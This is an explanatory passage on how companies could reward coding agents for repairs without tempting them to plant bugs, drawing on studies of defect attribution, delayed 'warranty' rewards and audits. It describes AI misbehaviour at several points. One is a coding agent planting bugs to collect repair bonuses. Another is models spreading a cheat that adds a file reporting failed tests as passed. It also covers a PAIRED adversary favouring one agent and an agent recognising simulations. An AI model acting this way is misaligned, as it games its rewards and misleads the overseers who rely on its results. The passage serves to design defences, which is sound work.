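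A comparison run can separate problems caused by the agent's earlier code from the difficulty of the task itself. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks from real Python projects in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. The developers' versions had passed all the earlier tests that still applied, so if one of those tests failed in the agent's version, the agent's code was responsible.

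Across 1,996 such pairs, agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. Two-thirds of the versions they inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed those tests and didn't already solve the next task. It came mainly from leftover defects, which a company can count and charge for, rather than from code that was harder to work with.

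### Tracing through version history

For older software, the main evidence is the version history, a series of saved changes called commits. A method from 2005, known as SZZ after its inventors, looks up which earlier commit last changed the lines that a repair deleted or modified. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) explains that this method finds nothing if the repair only adds lines, such as a missing check on a function's inputs.

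Risse and Böhme had a language-model agent search the history of the repaired files instead. It picked short phrases from the repair, searched for them in earlier changes and read the matches. On bugs from the Linux kernel, its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the 2005 method and 0.64 for the best previous method. The F1 score combines the share of named commits that are correct with the share of responsible commits found.

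In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) let the coding agent Claude Code search whole repositories for the commits that caused 79 bugs in Java projects. It found 78 percent of those commits, and 77 percent of the commits it named were correct. A search took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents. BugPilot uses 512 attempts per training update, so tracing one repair in each attempt would cost about $85 per update.

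This is close to the 80 percent in the billing example, but the company would also need to know how often the search attributes other people's bugs to the agent. In four of the six cases where Claude Code was clearly wrong, it chose a related change instead of the one that caused the bug. One of those changes was an earlier, incomplete repair. An agent that makes many honest repairs could therefore get a disproportionate share of the wrong blame.

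### Where attribution still fails

In another nine cases, Kondo and colleagues found that the cause was ambiguous or the record incomplete. Four of these involved code with a hidden bug that did no harm until a later change used the code differently, so either the change that introduced the bug or the later one could count as the cause. After removing the nine cases and correcting or removing wrong labels in others, they measured an F1 score of 0.938 on the remaining 67. A company that penalizes agents for defects can't exclude ambiguous cases as easily.

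Suppose the billing software's date routine has never handled leap years, but nobody noticed until the agent's new export function sent it a leap-year date. A test that calls the date routine directly will fail on the old software, which clears the agent. A test that goes through the export function can't run on the old software, which lacks that function, so it can't clear the agent. The verdict therefore depends on how the test is written, and the agent may be the one writing it.

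Some faults are caused by several changes together. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for creating practice tasks, produces bugs by making edits to different parts of a program. Each edit is reasonable alone, but they don't work together. Undoing either edit might remove the failure, so both are causes. If the company splits a penalty of 2 equally between them, the penalty for each edit is only 1, which is too little to deter sabotage in the billing example. If it applies the full penalty to each edit, it may penalize honest work too heavily.

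Bugs that surface late are harder to trace because files change and code moves. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* could follow only commits with an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as a bot's account or a co-author line. A company that runs its own agent can keep better records, but it may not see how customers later change the code.

Studies of large numbers of commits can't settle individual cases either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used an SZZ program to compare agents' contributions with humans' and found no sign that agents' work carried a higher risk of defects. But in the test by Kondo and colleagues, only 28 percent of the basic SZZ method's identifications were correct. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commit messages contained words associated with bug fixes, 1.32 times the human rate in the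 same projects. This figure doesn't show how many of those bugs Claude Code had introduced.

### Agents rarely repair their own earlier mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the work on every request, but the agents never saw the results. In 23 to 43 percent of runs, depending on the model, the agent broke a passing test while working on a later request, usually a test of its own earlier work. Agents eventually fixed only 14 to 33 percent of test failures.

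This is evidence against the idea that current agents habitually break things and then fix them, at least when they aren't rewarded for doing so. But it also means they leave behind many defects that someone might later reward them for repairing.

Agents are poor at noticing these defects, so a company can't rely on an agent to report the damage it causes. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend software features in stages. Earlier defects were present in 72.9 percent of the later stages that failed. In about 95 percent of stages following a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53 percent of the time. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a model revised the software around a coding agent and tried to predict which tasks each revision would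 break, but it foresaw only 11.1 percent of them.

Asking for repairs can cause damage too. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling agents that a request had failed and letting them try once more raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. It also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which something broke along the way. If each repair earned a bonus, the agent could earn further reward by fixing some of that new damage.

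Gradual decline is even harder to charge to an agent, because no single edit need be a defect. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extended their own programs over three to eight steps. In 77 percent of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. Pan and colleagues found no measurable harm from code that passed every earlier test, but their sequences had only three tasks, and the harm may take longer to appear.

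### Rewards with a warranty

A warranty is a form of liability, the rule that worked best in the market experiments. The equivalent in training is to withhold part of an agent's reward until hidden bugs have had time to appear, or to revise the reward afterward.

Penalizing agents for the defects they cause could correct the choice between the careful and careless ticket agents. The careful version solved 60 tickets a month. The careless one solved 155 but caused 100. If the company subtracts 1 point for each ticket it traces to a version's own edits, perfect tracing gives the careless version 55 points, fewer than the careful one. If tracing finds only 80 of the 100, the careless version scores 75 and again beats the careful one. Raising the penalty to 1.25 points per traced ticket lowers the careless version's score to 55 again.

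The length of the warranty matters too. In the study of missed defects by Patel and colleagues, the median time before repair was 88 days, so a warranty of that length would cover about half of such defects. If the company could trace 80 percent of those, the agent would lose the withheld reward for 40 percent of the defects it planted. To outweigh a later repair bonus of 1, the company would have to withhold more than 2.5. If the original edit earned only 1, the company couldn't withhold that much and would need an additional penalty. The agent would also gain from bugs that surface just after the warranty ends.

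Learning from such rewards is slow. At Cursor's pace of release, the result would arrive hundreds of versions after the one that made the edits.

It is also noisy, because most edits cause no trouble. If 2 percent of careful edits and 4 percent of careless ones eventually prove faulty, the company would need to follow about 600 edits of each kind before the difference clearly stood out from chance. A company with many customers could collect that many edits quickly, but would still have to wait for the bugs to appear. To give rewards immediately, it could train a model on old edits and their outcomes to predict which new edits will cause trouble, but this would bring back the problem of an inaccurate monitor.

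### One model to find faults and another to fix them

Having one model report bugs and another repair them isn't enough to stop a coding agent from causing faults. The repairing model can still plant a bug while editing, wait for the other model to report it, and earn the bonus for fixing it. To prevent this, the company would have to send each bug to a model that had no part in writing the faulty code.

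Two copies of the same model count as one agent for this purpose. If one copy leaves easy bugs and the other repairs them, and the company trains or selects the model on their combined results, it rewards the shared policy for both leaving and repairing the bugs. Separate models have a similar problem if they share a reward. If both earn a bonus for each closed bug, the finder gains from the bugs that the fixer plants.

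An experiment with a method called PAIRED shows how shared incentives can corrupt an evaluator. The method, described in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and an adversary that sets their tasks. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should encourage it to set the easiest tasks that the antagonist can do but the protagonist fails.

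Dharna and colleagues describe what happened when the researchers tried this with simulated robots. The adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an attempt. It appeared to recognize which agent it faced, and it made the task easy for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. This widened the gap between them, which benefited both the antagonist and the adversary. The researchers didn't establish how the adversary told the agents apart, but the two may have moved differently enough for it to distinguish them.

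Opposed rewards would remove the shared gain. For example, the company could give the finder a reward of 0.5 for each real bug and subtract 0.5 from the reward of the model that introduced it. Planting a bug for the finder would then add nothing to the pair's combined reward, although this again depends on accurate tracing.

Even models with separate weights and rewards can influence each other through the code they share. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat a faulty test system, for instance by adding a file that reported failed tests as passed. They then showed the cheating programs to other models as examples from a teammate. Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 52 percent of its own programs after seeing three examples, and in 85 percent after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed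 below 1 percent.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating spreads along a chain of agents that learn from one another's passing programs. When it is still rare, each step multiplies its share by about

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its chance of passing when it sees none. With five examples, a θ of 0.1 and a u of 0.4, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. If the agents pass 80 percent of the time without help, R falls to about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest programs crowd out the cheats.

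Having a separate model review each program reduced the number of cheats that got through, in several cases to nearly zero. But even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that a program had passed the tests. A fault finder should therefore judge the code without seeing the fixer's score. The study didn't test whether a habit of planting bugs spreads in the same way.

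### Test tasks with a known number of faults

Undercover audits work because the researchers know what is wrong with the car or the patient. A company can do the same with software by planting a known number of bugs, sometimes zero. *SWE-Hub* can supply the bugs, along with reports that describe the symptoms but not the cause.

The most useful tasks for detecting sabotage are those with no known bugs. If the agent repairs something, the company can run the relevant test on the original software, and if the test passes, the agent has repaired its own damage. To find out whether a repair bonus caused this, the company would compare how often versions of the agent trained with and without the bonus repair their own damage. If the rates were 10 and 5 percent, about 220 tasks per version would be enough to detect the difference.

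Such tasks can also deter sabotage during training. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have no known bugs and the agent can't tell which. In the billing example, planting bugs would then lower the agent's average reward if the penalty on those tasks were above 9. A penalty that large discouraged honest repair when the tracing program caught only 10 percent of planted bugs, but it wouldn't here, because the company would apply it only when the original software passed the test. With the original version of GRPO, however, more than half of the tasks would need to have no known bugs, because increasing the penalty doesn't make up for applying it less often.

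An audit is informative only if the agent behaves as it would on real work, and Cursor's Composer can sometimes tell when it is in a simulation. The company could reduce this problem by using real maintenance requests on copies of customers' projects, with their permission. It would then know less about which bugs were already there, so it would have to rely more on testing the original software.
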